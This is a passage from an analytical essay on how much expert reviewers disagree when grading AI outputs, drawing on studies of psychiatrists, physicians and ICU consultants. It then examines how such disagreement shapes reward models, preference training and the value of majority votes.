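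The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's α, an agreement statistic that, like κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For boundaries it was −0.20, which they take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the ICC was positive, which means the three sets of scores tended to rise and fall together slightly. A large difference in strictness can push α below zero even when reviewers' scores don't move in opposite directions. The researchers also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had given a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the rate was barely higher than usual.

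Disagreement varied with the kind of risk in the message. Averaged over all eight factors, it was highest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was lowest for replies about ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues call this a high-stakes paradox, since one might expect experts to agree most where the safety rules are clearest.

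The paradox rests on a gap of only 0.14 points on a five-point scale between the suicide and ADHD replies (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). Reviewers may also have less room to disagree about ADHD replies, because few of them could do serious harm and most of their harm scores would be near 5. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 26% of cases about emergency referrals, slightly above the overall rate but below the 30% for cases about whether the chatbot should have asked for more information.

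### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and could fail a safe reply if it was so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again.

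Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. Because a chatbot lacks information about how isolated its user is or what care the user can reach, C wanted replies to state explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy.

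Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold coherent and legitimate but incompatible clinical philosophies. On this view, a third opinion or a longer discussion cannot settle their disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. Averaging the scores doesn't settle it either. When A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, a model trained on the averages would learn from a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

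The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, since C described a rule that would produce almost exactly the scores C gave. They explain the harm scores less well. On both harm scales a 5 means no harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 show that C saw the least danger in the replies. B saw the most, and A, whom the researchers call "safety-first", came in between. The three outlooks don't predict that order. The researchers took C's averages to mean that C saw the most danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. C may have read the harm scales backwards, but then the scores would reflect a mistake rather than C's outlook.

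The wording of the boundaries scale may also have caused some of the gap. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 describes one that clearly states its role and recommends professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a professional and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither level. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Asking about the disclaimer and overstepping separately would have shown whether C and A saw different things in a reply or only weighed them differently.

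### 186 physicians and yes/no criteria

HealthBench's physicians made much narrower judgments, deciding in each case whether one chatbot reply met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases covering 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all marks were "met", much of the agreement would have occurred by chance, and the figures imply a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of roughly 0.37.

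A Chinese project shows how much that figure depends on the mix of yes and no decisions. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, applied 30 yes/no criteria to each of 2,750 answers from 11 language models. The groups agreed on roughly 77% of the 82,500 decisions, about the same as in HealthBench. But each group marked only slightly more than half of the criteria as met, so κ comes to about 0.54.

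In the Chinese data, agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers. The groups agreed poorly on more than a quarter of the answers from the two models with the least agreement, compared with about 6% for the three models with the most. Different physicians graded different models, so differences between graders may explain some of this gap. Low agreement was common when an answer was broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, who should not take a drug or what the follow-up should be.

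The breakdown of HealthBench marks described earlier attributed 2.4% of the variation to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to neither. Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for reasons why physicians disagreed on some cases and not others, but found little. Replies met some criteria much more often than others, but the criterion explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably. When they removed the marks of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

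Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which a further question to the user could clear up. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity, which remains however much the user tells the chatbot. This gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare:

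| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases on which physicians disagreed divided by the share on which they agreed. The odds are 0.15 (13.2 / 86.8) for messages with no uncertainty and 0.39 (28.0 / 72.0) for messages with reducible uncertainty, about two and a half times as high.

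Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, probably because the physicians were not asked to resolve it. Two physicians can hold different views of a contested treatment and still agree that a reply describes the evidence as uncertain. But when the user's message leaves out something important, they have to guess at the user's situation to judge whether the reply suits it, and they may guess differently.

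The finding is tentative because the comparison did not control for which criterion the physicians were applying, and messages with missing context may have had criteria that are harder to apply. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, about as much as the choice of criterion, so differences between criteria could account for much of the effect. Most of the disagreement in HealthBench still has no known cause.

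### Why the raters seem to matter in one study and not the other

Both papers report an ICC, but they measure different things with it. Jafari and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, so a low ICC means poor agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas report a "physician ICC" of 2.4%, which is the share of variation that comes from differences in the physicians' overall leniency, so a low figure means the physicians were about equally lenient. At one point, Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 for clinicians in another study, as if the two measured the same thing. κ is a fairer comparison. It was about 0.37 for HealthBench's physicians, which means they often disagreed too.

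A single leniency figure for each person also hides differences that cancel out. C scored boundaries 1.69 points lower than A but scored harm about 0.4 points more favourably, and over all eight factors the gap between them is only 0.55 points. Something similar seems to have happened in HealthBench. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, the share of variation they attributed to the criterion itself fell by about half, from 15.8%. That suggests around 8% of the variation came from physicians applying particular criteria more or less strictly, three times as much as came from their general leniency.

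The number of raters also matters, because one unusual person has little effect on an average over 186 physicians but can dominate a group of three. Even if the three psychiatrists were a random sample of their profession, the true spread of strictness among psychiatrists could be from about half to six times what the study observed. The result shows that three qualified people can differ this much, but not that they usually do.

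The form of the question probably contributed too. On a five-point scale, reviewers have to decide what score an ordinary reply deserves, so two who see the same faults can give it a 2 and a 4. With a yes/no criterion, they only have to decide whether the reply meets it. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with two AI systems in simulated consultations, using both a checklist of specific actions and broad ratings. When a second actor played the same patient, the ranking on total checklist score hardly changed, but rankings on qualities such as how clearly the doctor explained things were much less stable. The comparison covered only ten scenarios.

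Yes/no answers do not guarantee agreement, however. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students judged each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Merging the three possible labels into two raised agreement (κ) from 0.35 to 0.55 on whether the answer addressed the question, because many disagreements had been between "yes" and "partially". Merging barely changed κ on whether the answer used evidence from the patient's notes (from 0.22 to 0.24) or general medical knowledge (from 0.16 to 0.15). The students evidently disagreed about what counted as using evidence or knowledge.

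Neither 2026 study can separate pattern noise from occasion noise. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and nobody graded the same case twice. The psychiatrists also scored each reply only once. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of their unexplained 81.8%, but they take that range from research on pathologists.

### Can experts agree on high-stakes replies?

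Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement, because the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. The interviews are good evidence that principle was involved in A and C's dispute over disclaimers. The claim is much weaker for the other scores, because nobody knows how many of them the psychiatrists would have changed on a second reading. Pathologists who read the same skin biopsy twice changed their own answer a third of the time.

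The psychiatrists also had only one message and one reply to judge from, whereas in a clinic they would have seen the patient's face and known some of the history. B explained in the interview that each rater had to picture the person receiving the reply, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If one rater pictures a teenager who lives alone and another pictures an adult already in treatment, they could score the same reply differently while agreeing completely about how to treat both people. This is what HealthBench calls reducible uncertainty, and a longer conversation or a short description of the user would remove some of it.

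Other teams have found much better agreement on the same high-risk subjects. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Six licensed clinicians took part, with three judging each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for all the psychiatrists' scores together.

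Their method differed from the psychiatrists' in several ways that could explain this. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, each tied to a rating. The form also settled in advance the question that had divided A and C, by classing a chatbot that never mentioned being an AI as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked how well the clinicians agreed and gave them general feedback.

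The 0.77 may somewhat overstate how much clinicians agree. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the evaluation, so they may have shared an approach. The figure also pools the five aspects, so part of the measured agreement comes from the clinicians knowing that chatbots nearly always pass some aspects and often fail others.

The clinicians still disagreed on a quarter of the judgments. When two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other (63 of 229 pairs). In about a third of the conversations, they disagreed on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human help. If a single reviewer decided whether to approve each reply, some replies would therefore count as either best practice or potentially harmful depending on the reviewer, even with a detailed form.

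Raters can also agree closely on replies to people with hallucinations or delusions, where the psychiatrists disagreed most. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) wrote seven yes/no questions with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, tried them on a few examples and rewrote those with poor agreement. Two raters then applied the questions to 64 chatbot replies and reached a κ of 0.80, though with only two raters, some of that agreement could be luck.

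Without such detailed preparation, agreement may be closer to the HealthBench level. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI gives no κ, but κ would be roughly 0.4 to 0.55 if about half of the replies were rated desirable.

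A defender of the psychiatrists' study could answer that the high figures come from avoiding the hard question. Reese and colleagues count a chatbot's reply as unsafe if it challenges a delusion or gives any practical advice beyond recommending professional help. Raters who apply these rules will agree, but B might well object that a reply written to follow them would drive people away.

The defender has a point, but it is more about who should write the rules than whether reviewers can apply them. An organisation that requires a disclaimer can tell A and C, and both can check for it even if they disagree with the rule. Reviewers at the gate would then disagree much less about boundaries, and the dispute would move to the people who set the rule. In a new kind of case, nobody has set a rule yet, so a single reviewer ends up making policy, perhaps without noticing.

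### Agreement on other kinds of AI output

Published figures can make individual reviewers look more consistent than they are. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans by AI models and doctors. The reported intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), from 0.75 to 0.94, measure the reliability of the five experts' average rating. The equivalent figures for a single expert are about 0.37 to 0.76.

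The same reviewers can also agree well on one quality and poorly on another. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (κ) was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the person and 0.69 on how well it helped them see the situation differently, but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the person had said. The last figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

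Experts agreed more when they only had to choose the better of two texts. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared literature reviews written by AI systems, and pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time. Differences in how strict reviewers are overall (level noise) don't affect a direct comparison, but they can affect the decision at a gate, where a reviewer must judge whether a single proposal is good enough.

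The closest parallel to such a gate is in open-source software, where the programmers who maintain a project (its maintainers) review each proposed code change and either accept it or send it back. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed an automated test, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes were AI-written, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

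The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, all of which had already passed a real review. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate that AI-written changes could reach, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its changes. The decisions were hypothetical, and a project's standards may have changed since it accepted the original change, so not all of the 32% rejection rate reflects disagreement between reviewers. The sample is also small, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Even at 80%, one in five changes that had passed a real review would not pass a second one without revision.

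## What models learn when their reviewers disagree

Suppose an AI agent that orders a company's supplies proposes to pay a supplier before the goods arrive, something it has never done. Reviewer A would always allow this, and reviewers B and C would always refuse. The company sends each request to one of the three at random. What the agent learns depends on how it uses their decisions.

If the software keeps the first decision as a precedent, it will pay early with probability 1/3, because that is the chance that reviewer A handled the first request. Two companies with the same software and the same three reviewers could end up with opposite rules.

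If the company collects many decisions, about a third of them will be approvals. A model trained to fit their average refuses every time it has to answer yes or no, so A's view has no effect on its behaviour. With few decisions, A may happen to handle most of the requests, and the average then favours approval. The chance of this is 26% with three requests, 14% with nine and 4% with 25.

A system that copies the decision from the most similar past request does not follow a single rule, so its answer can depend on the wording. It might match a request to pay "ahead of delivery" to one that A approved, and a request to pay "before the goods arrive" to one that C refused.

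The records may also show who made each decision. Suppose A works in sales, B and C work in finance, and each record lists the reviewer's department. A model can then predict every past decision by learning that sales allows early payment and finance refuses it. It may then allow new requests that mention sales, although nobody at the company made such a rule.

### Agents that copy stored cases

Agents with a memory of past tasks tend to copy the outputs stored in it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent looked up similar tasks in its memory. The more closely a new task resembled the stored ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored outputs, even when those were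 wrong.

The accuracy of the hospital and driving agents depended heavily on which results entered this memory. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, the hospital agent answered 17% of questions correctly. This fell to 13% when it stored every result and rose to 39% when a simulated human reviewer admitted only correct results. The driving agent's figures were 41%, 32% and 51%, and the network agent's hardly differed. The simulated reviewer compared each result with the known answer, so it never made a mistake. Real reviewers who disagree would admit different results, and the agent would copy whichever ones were stored.

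The driving agent looked up only the most similar case, so it most closely matches the nearest-precedent system above. The other two looked up three or four cases, so once the memory held several decisions on the same subject, the rest could outnumber a single unusual one.

An early decision can also lead to new memories that repeat it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent writes into new memories, and calls the second process reproduction. If A's approval came first, the purchasing agent would pay early and might store the payment as an example of normal practice. Later requests would then match two entries that both go back to A.

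Some researchers deliberately build models whose predictions depend on the reviewer. One model in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) receives the annotator's ID along with the text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes networks with a separate layer for each annotator that learns that person's reliability and bias. A company that leaves the reviewer's department in its training data could get a similar effect unintentionally. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) points out that radiologists trained in different clinical settings may legitimately disagree about a faint shadow, so leaving the hospital's name in medical training data could have the same effect.

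### Eleven consultants, eleven models

The most direct test of whether different reviewers produce different models comes from intensive care. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used 60 hourly patient records from a Glasgow hospital. Each record contained six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. Eleven consultants each graded all 60 records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability).

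The researchers trained one model on each consultant's grades. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half of the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half came from the last hour before a patient died there.

The models often gave the same patient different grades. The average κ between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Across all 11 models, κ was 0.267 for the patients who died and 0.174 for those who left alive, so the models agreed less about who was well enough to leave.

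Consultants 2 and 8 show how a reviewer's grading habits carry over to a model. Consultant 2 gave six of the 60 records an E and two a C, while Consultant 8 gave one an E and 22 a C. The model trained on Consultant 2's grades gave an E to 11.2% of the Bern records (about 290), compared with 1.5% (about 40) for Consultant 8's model. The models also relied on different measurements. For A grades, the dose of noradrenaline seemed to matter most to Consultant 4 and the oxygen supplied to Consultant 2.

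Some of the disagreement between models must come from poor learning from 60 examples rather than from differences between the consultants. When the researchers tested each model on records held back from its training, it matched its own consultant's grades on only 50% to 77% of them. The researchers reported these results as F1 scores, using a version of F1 that equals the share of correct grades when each record has exactly one grade. Other types of model gave similar results, so the choice of random forests does not explain these scores. The researchers could have measured how much models disagree when the reviewer stays the same by having each consultant grade the records twice and training a model on each set of grades.

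### The majority model and the "learnable" consultants

Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained a model on the majority grade for each record, and it scored 0.254 on the Bern data. A model trained on the majority grade of only the consultants with the most learnable labels, those whose own models had scored above 0.7 on held-back records, scored 0.438. The researchers concluded that a team should check how learnable each expert's labels are before taking a vote.

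The scores call for caution because the two models were right about 25% and 44% of the time, while a model that graded every patient A would have scored 50%. The test counted only an A as correct for the half of patients who left alive, and only an E for the half who died, so any B, C or D was an error. A model could therefore score higher by using the extreme grades more often, even if its judgment was no better. Consultants 2 and 4, both among the most learnable, had the models with the most correct A grades.

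A second test supports this explanation. The researchers averaged each model's grades over five hours on a scale from 1 (A) to 5 (E). In one version, they counted an average of 3 or below as a prediction that the patient would leave alive, and 4 or above as a prediction of death. Under this more lenient rule, the model based on learnable consultants did only slightly better than the majority model. Most of its advantage in the first test seems to have come from how middle grades were scored.

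Learnability measures whether a consultant applies a consistent rule, which may be a bad one. A consultant who graded all 60 patients C would be perfectly learnable, but the grades would be useless. There is also no obvious cutoff between consistent and inconsistent reviewers, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency varied continuously among annotators, with no separate group of bad ones. The researchers had no outcomes for the 60 Glasgow patients, so they could not check whether the learnable consultants had graded more accurately.

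The researchers also investigated whether a "super expert" exists whose judgment should settle disagreements. The data were anonymous, so they did not know who was senior. Instead they checked whether the consultants whose models did best on the Glasgow records also had the best models on the Bern records. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea. With only 11 consultants, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85. In the five-hour tests it was 0.64 under a strict scoring rule and −0.51 under the lenient one. A senior consultant's judgment may also be excellent but hard for a simple model to copy. Whether a super expert exists therefore remains open, but the finding that models trained on different consultants disagree did not depend on either of these weak tests.

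### Divided preferences

The datasets used to train chatbots on human preferences are much larger. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose earlier public versions included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people, and its original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

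The researchers called a pair of replies diverging if people disagreed about which was better and at least one person had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified the likely causes of disagreement in samples of these pairs, often finding more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
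|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the chatbot can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Factual errors or faulty output | 14% | 24% |

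Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences and different readings of the request, and relatively few from judges' mistakes. They could not have concluded this from the disagreement rate alone, because four judges with the same preference would still split on 40% of pairs if each accidentally chose the wrong reply 12% of the time. The researchers relied on their own reading of the replies, and did not ask the judges for their reasons or have them judge the same pair again. The judges were also mostly crowdworkers choosing between everyday replies, and disagreements between specialists may have a different mix of causes.

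### How reward models score a divided pair

A standard reward model gives each reply a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label. For new pairs, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the reply it favoured. On MultiPref, the averages were:

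| How people judged the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Strongly preferred opposite replies | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Both models were as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label made the second model less confident about everything, but did not teach it which pairs people disagreed on. This may be because annotators often disagree about visible features such as length. If most of them like longer replies, the model can learn to favour length without learning that a large minority dislikes it.

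The researchers tested this directly by using the difference in scores to guess which pairs had divided people. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Random guessing would get 0.5. The model trained on majority labels got 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and the model trained on all labels got 0.44 and 0.49.

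Their remedy gives each reply a mean score and a spread, so the predicted difference between two replies is a bell curve. The model divides this curve into the possible human answers. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each answer matches the actual share.

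Suppose that in each of two pairs of replies, the first reply is better by 0.2 on average. In one pair, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, and the model predicts that 83% of people will call it a tie. In the other, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the model predicts that only 26% will call it a tie, while 19% will strongly prefer the first reply and 13% will strongly prefer the second. A single score per reply cannot show whether people are indifferent or divided, because the average difference is the same in both pairs.

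This model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the standard one (66% on MultiPref for both) and was better at finding divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts how many people will give a reply each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to remove divided pairs or handle them separately, which is cheaper than collecting several judgments of every pair. The same method could select proposals for a second review at a gate. But with an AUROC of 0.65, it would miss many disputed proposals, leaving them with one reviewer, and the model would still need training cases with several reviewers.

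Testing can also hide the disagreement when companies use another language model to judge replies. On divided MultiPref pairs, such a judge picked a winner 74% of the time, about as often as on agreed pairs. The researchers also used their method to find the 50 most divisive requests in a public test. In 21 of them, some replies complied and others refused, and the AI judge always preferred the reply that complied. A purchasing agent that learned A's rule could therefore do well on such a test even though two of the three reviewers would have refused.

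### Random errors in preference data

A developer might argue that disagreement does little harm because preference training works despite it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how much error this training can tolerate. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them and trained a smaller language model on the result. They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's summaries and chat replies after training to those from before.

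When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the preferences were wrong but did harm at 50%, where the labels were random.

Arithmetic helps to explain this pattern, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. Among 100 labels, a 10% error rate leaves a net 80 correct labels, a 40% rate leaves 20, and a 45% rate leaves 10. Raising the error rate from zero to 10% therefore removes a fifth of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half of what is left.

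If the error rate is known, a developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Gao and colleagues used, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let a be the training loss for a pair with its recorded preference, b the loss with the preference reversed, and ε the share of labels that are wrong. The corrected loss is

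((1 − ε)a − εb) / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this over correct and reversed labels equals the loss the developer would have obtained from clean data. When ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the correct answers.

The correction would be a mistake in the purchasing example. A third of the decisions on early payment are approvals, so a developer who assumed that everyone agreed would set ε to 1/3. The corrected share of approvals, (1/3 − ε) / (1 − 2ε), would then be zero. The method would treat all of A's decisions as slips and train the model to give approval a probability of zero.

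Estimates of error in real data may make the same assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 4% of labels are wrong in one public dataset, 39% in a second and 48% in a third. The results of Gao and colleagues imply that labels with 48% errors would be almost worthless. It seems more likely that the highest estimates count some real differences in preference as errors.

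### Errors with a pattern

Errors are much harder to handle when they follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed some preferences at random and, in a separate test, reversed them based on the length of the replies, as if some annotators preferred shorter text. Once the length-based reversals reached 20% of labels, a training method designed to cope with noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

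An experiment in *PrefMoE* (2026) comes closer to real disagreement. It used simulated movement tasks and increased the number of annotators, who had different preferences, from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of preference pairs the same. Standard reward models got worse as more annotators contributed. Filtering out suspicious labels helped little, because the labels were not mistakes. Only a model with several specialised parts, which could assign different preferences to different parts, kept roughly the same performance.

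Some kinds of reviewer disagreement do little harm to a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the labels hardly changed performance, and replacing 25% of labels with random ones reduced it only modestly. A reviewer who is equally strict with every reply still ranks them in the same order, though the strictness affects which replies pass a fixed cutoff.

Even one person's changes of mind may follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's condition while labeling systematically distorts the labels. For example, if reviewers always see the longest proposals at the end of the day, fatigue would affect the labels for those proposals most, and collecting more labels on the same schedule would repeat the distortion.

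### Telling slips from stable differences

An approval log may not show which kind of disagreement it contains. Suppose all three reviewers mean to refuse early payment, but each approves it by accident a third of the time. The log would again contain about one approval in three, and without the reviewers' names it would look the same as the log in which A always approves and B and C always refuse.

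With more data, the company would know the share of approvals more precisely, but not whether they came from accidents or from A. With 30 decisions, the measured share would usually fall within 17 percentage points of one third, and with 3,000, within 2 points. The model would refuse in both situations. If the approvals were accidents, training would have averaged them out and found the rule all three reviewers believe in. If they came from A, training would have resolved the reviewers' disagreement without anyone discussing it.

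The reviewers' names would reveal the difference, since A would account for every approval. Having all three judge the same requests would also reveal it, even without names:

| Decisions on one request | A always allows, B and C always refuse | Each allows by accident a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All refuse | 0% | 30% |
| One allows, two refuse | 100% | 44% |
| Two allow, one refuses | 0% | 22% |
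| All allow | 0% | 4% |

Reviewers usually disagree partly by accident and partly because they hold different views, as was probably true of the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies. Measuring the accidental part requires asking the same reviewer to judge the same item again.

A model of human preferences can also assume the wrong kind of difference between annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common approach that gives each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow a shared ranking. This number distinguishes careful annotators from careless ones. But A is careful and has a different ranking, so the model would have to represent A as careless or as reversing the shared ranking on every subject. Other models in the review let the number vary with the context or give annotators their own preferences.

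### Majority labels and individual labels

A company that already has several decisions on each case can train on the majority label or keep the individual ones. Keeping them need not complicate training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that picking one annotator's label at random on each pass through the data gives, on average, the same training objective as using the full distribution of labels. In tests on images, the two methods worked equally well when there were many annotators per image, and picking individual labels did slightly better when there were few.

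This result makes a single-reviewer gate look better for common cases. If the company assigns many similar cases to reviewers at random, the decisions together approximate the mix of views among its reviewers. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about random selection, and notes that training on one annotator's labels preserves that person's biases. A novel case does not benefit from this averaging, because only one reviewer decides it and there are no similar cases to balance that decision.

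In most comparisons, models perform better when their training data keeps the individual labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. The methods that performed best used either separate individual labels or soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer.

The benefit of training on all the reviewers' judgments, rather than only the majority's, depends on what the developer measures. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used about 3,100 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 76.9% of new pairs, and one trained on the full distribution of judgments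 matched it on 77.8%, a difference that could be chance. But training on the full distribution raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Making the training labels less certain by the same amount for every pair did not produce this gain.

Keeping the whole distribution of answers can also improve accuracy when many cases are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the benefit of correcting an image's label to the new majority answer from the further benefit of keeping the distribution. On a set of ambiguous images, keeping the distribution added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy.

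Majority labels sometimes work better than individual reviewers' labels. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024) asked practising lawyers to read people's descriptions of their problems and mark the passages that showed which area of law applied. A model trained on the passages most lawyers had marked did better than one trained on each lawyer's markings. This is one task, but it is closer to professional review than most of the others.

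Some disagreements between reviewers never reach the training data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used three more AI models to re-label 2,400 answers to legal questions, then rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels. Of 1,220 pairs, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and only 15 reversed. The procedure reduced detailed labels to simple comparisons, and most differences between judges were too small to change which answer won. In an approve-or-reject decision on a borderline update, however, a small difference in judgment can change the outcome.

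## What probability and simulation say about second opinions

Before paying for a second opinion on every update it oversees, an organisation needs to estimate how much this would improve its decisions. Probability theory can be used to calculate the improvement for idealised reviewers who err independently. Researchers have also simulated panels by combining the answers that real pathologists, radiologists and family doctors gave separately. These panels were usually more accurate than a single reader, but they still made many errors in the categories on which readers disagree most.

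### A majority of three

Suppose a proposed update has one right decision, and each of three reviewers finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the two, each with probability p²(1 − p). The total is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority. Below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single reviewer. For example, if each reviewer is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

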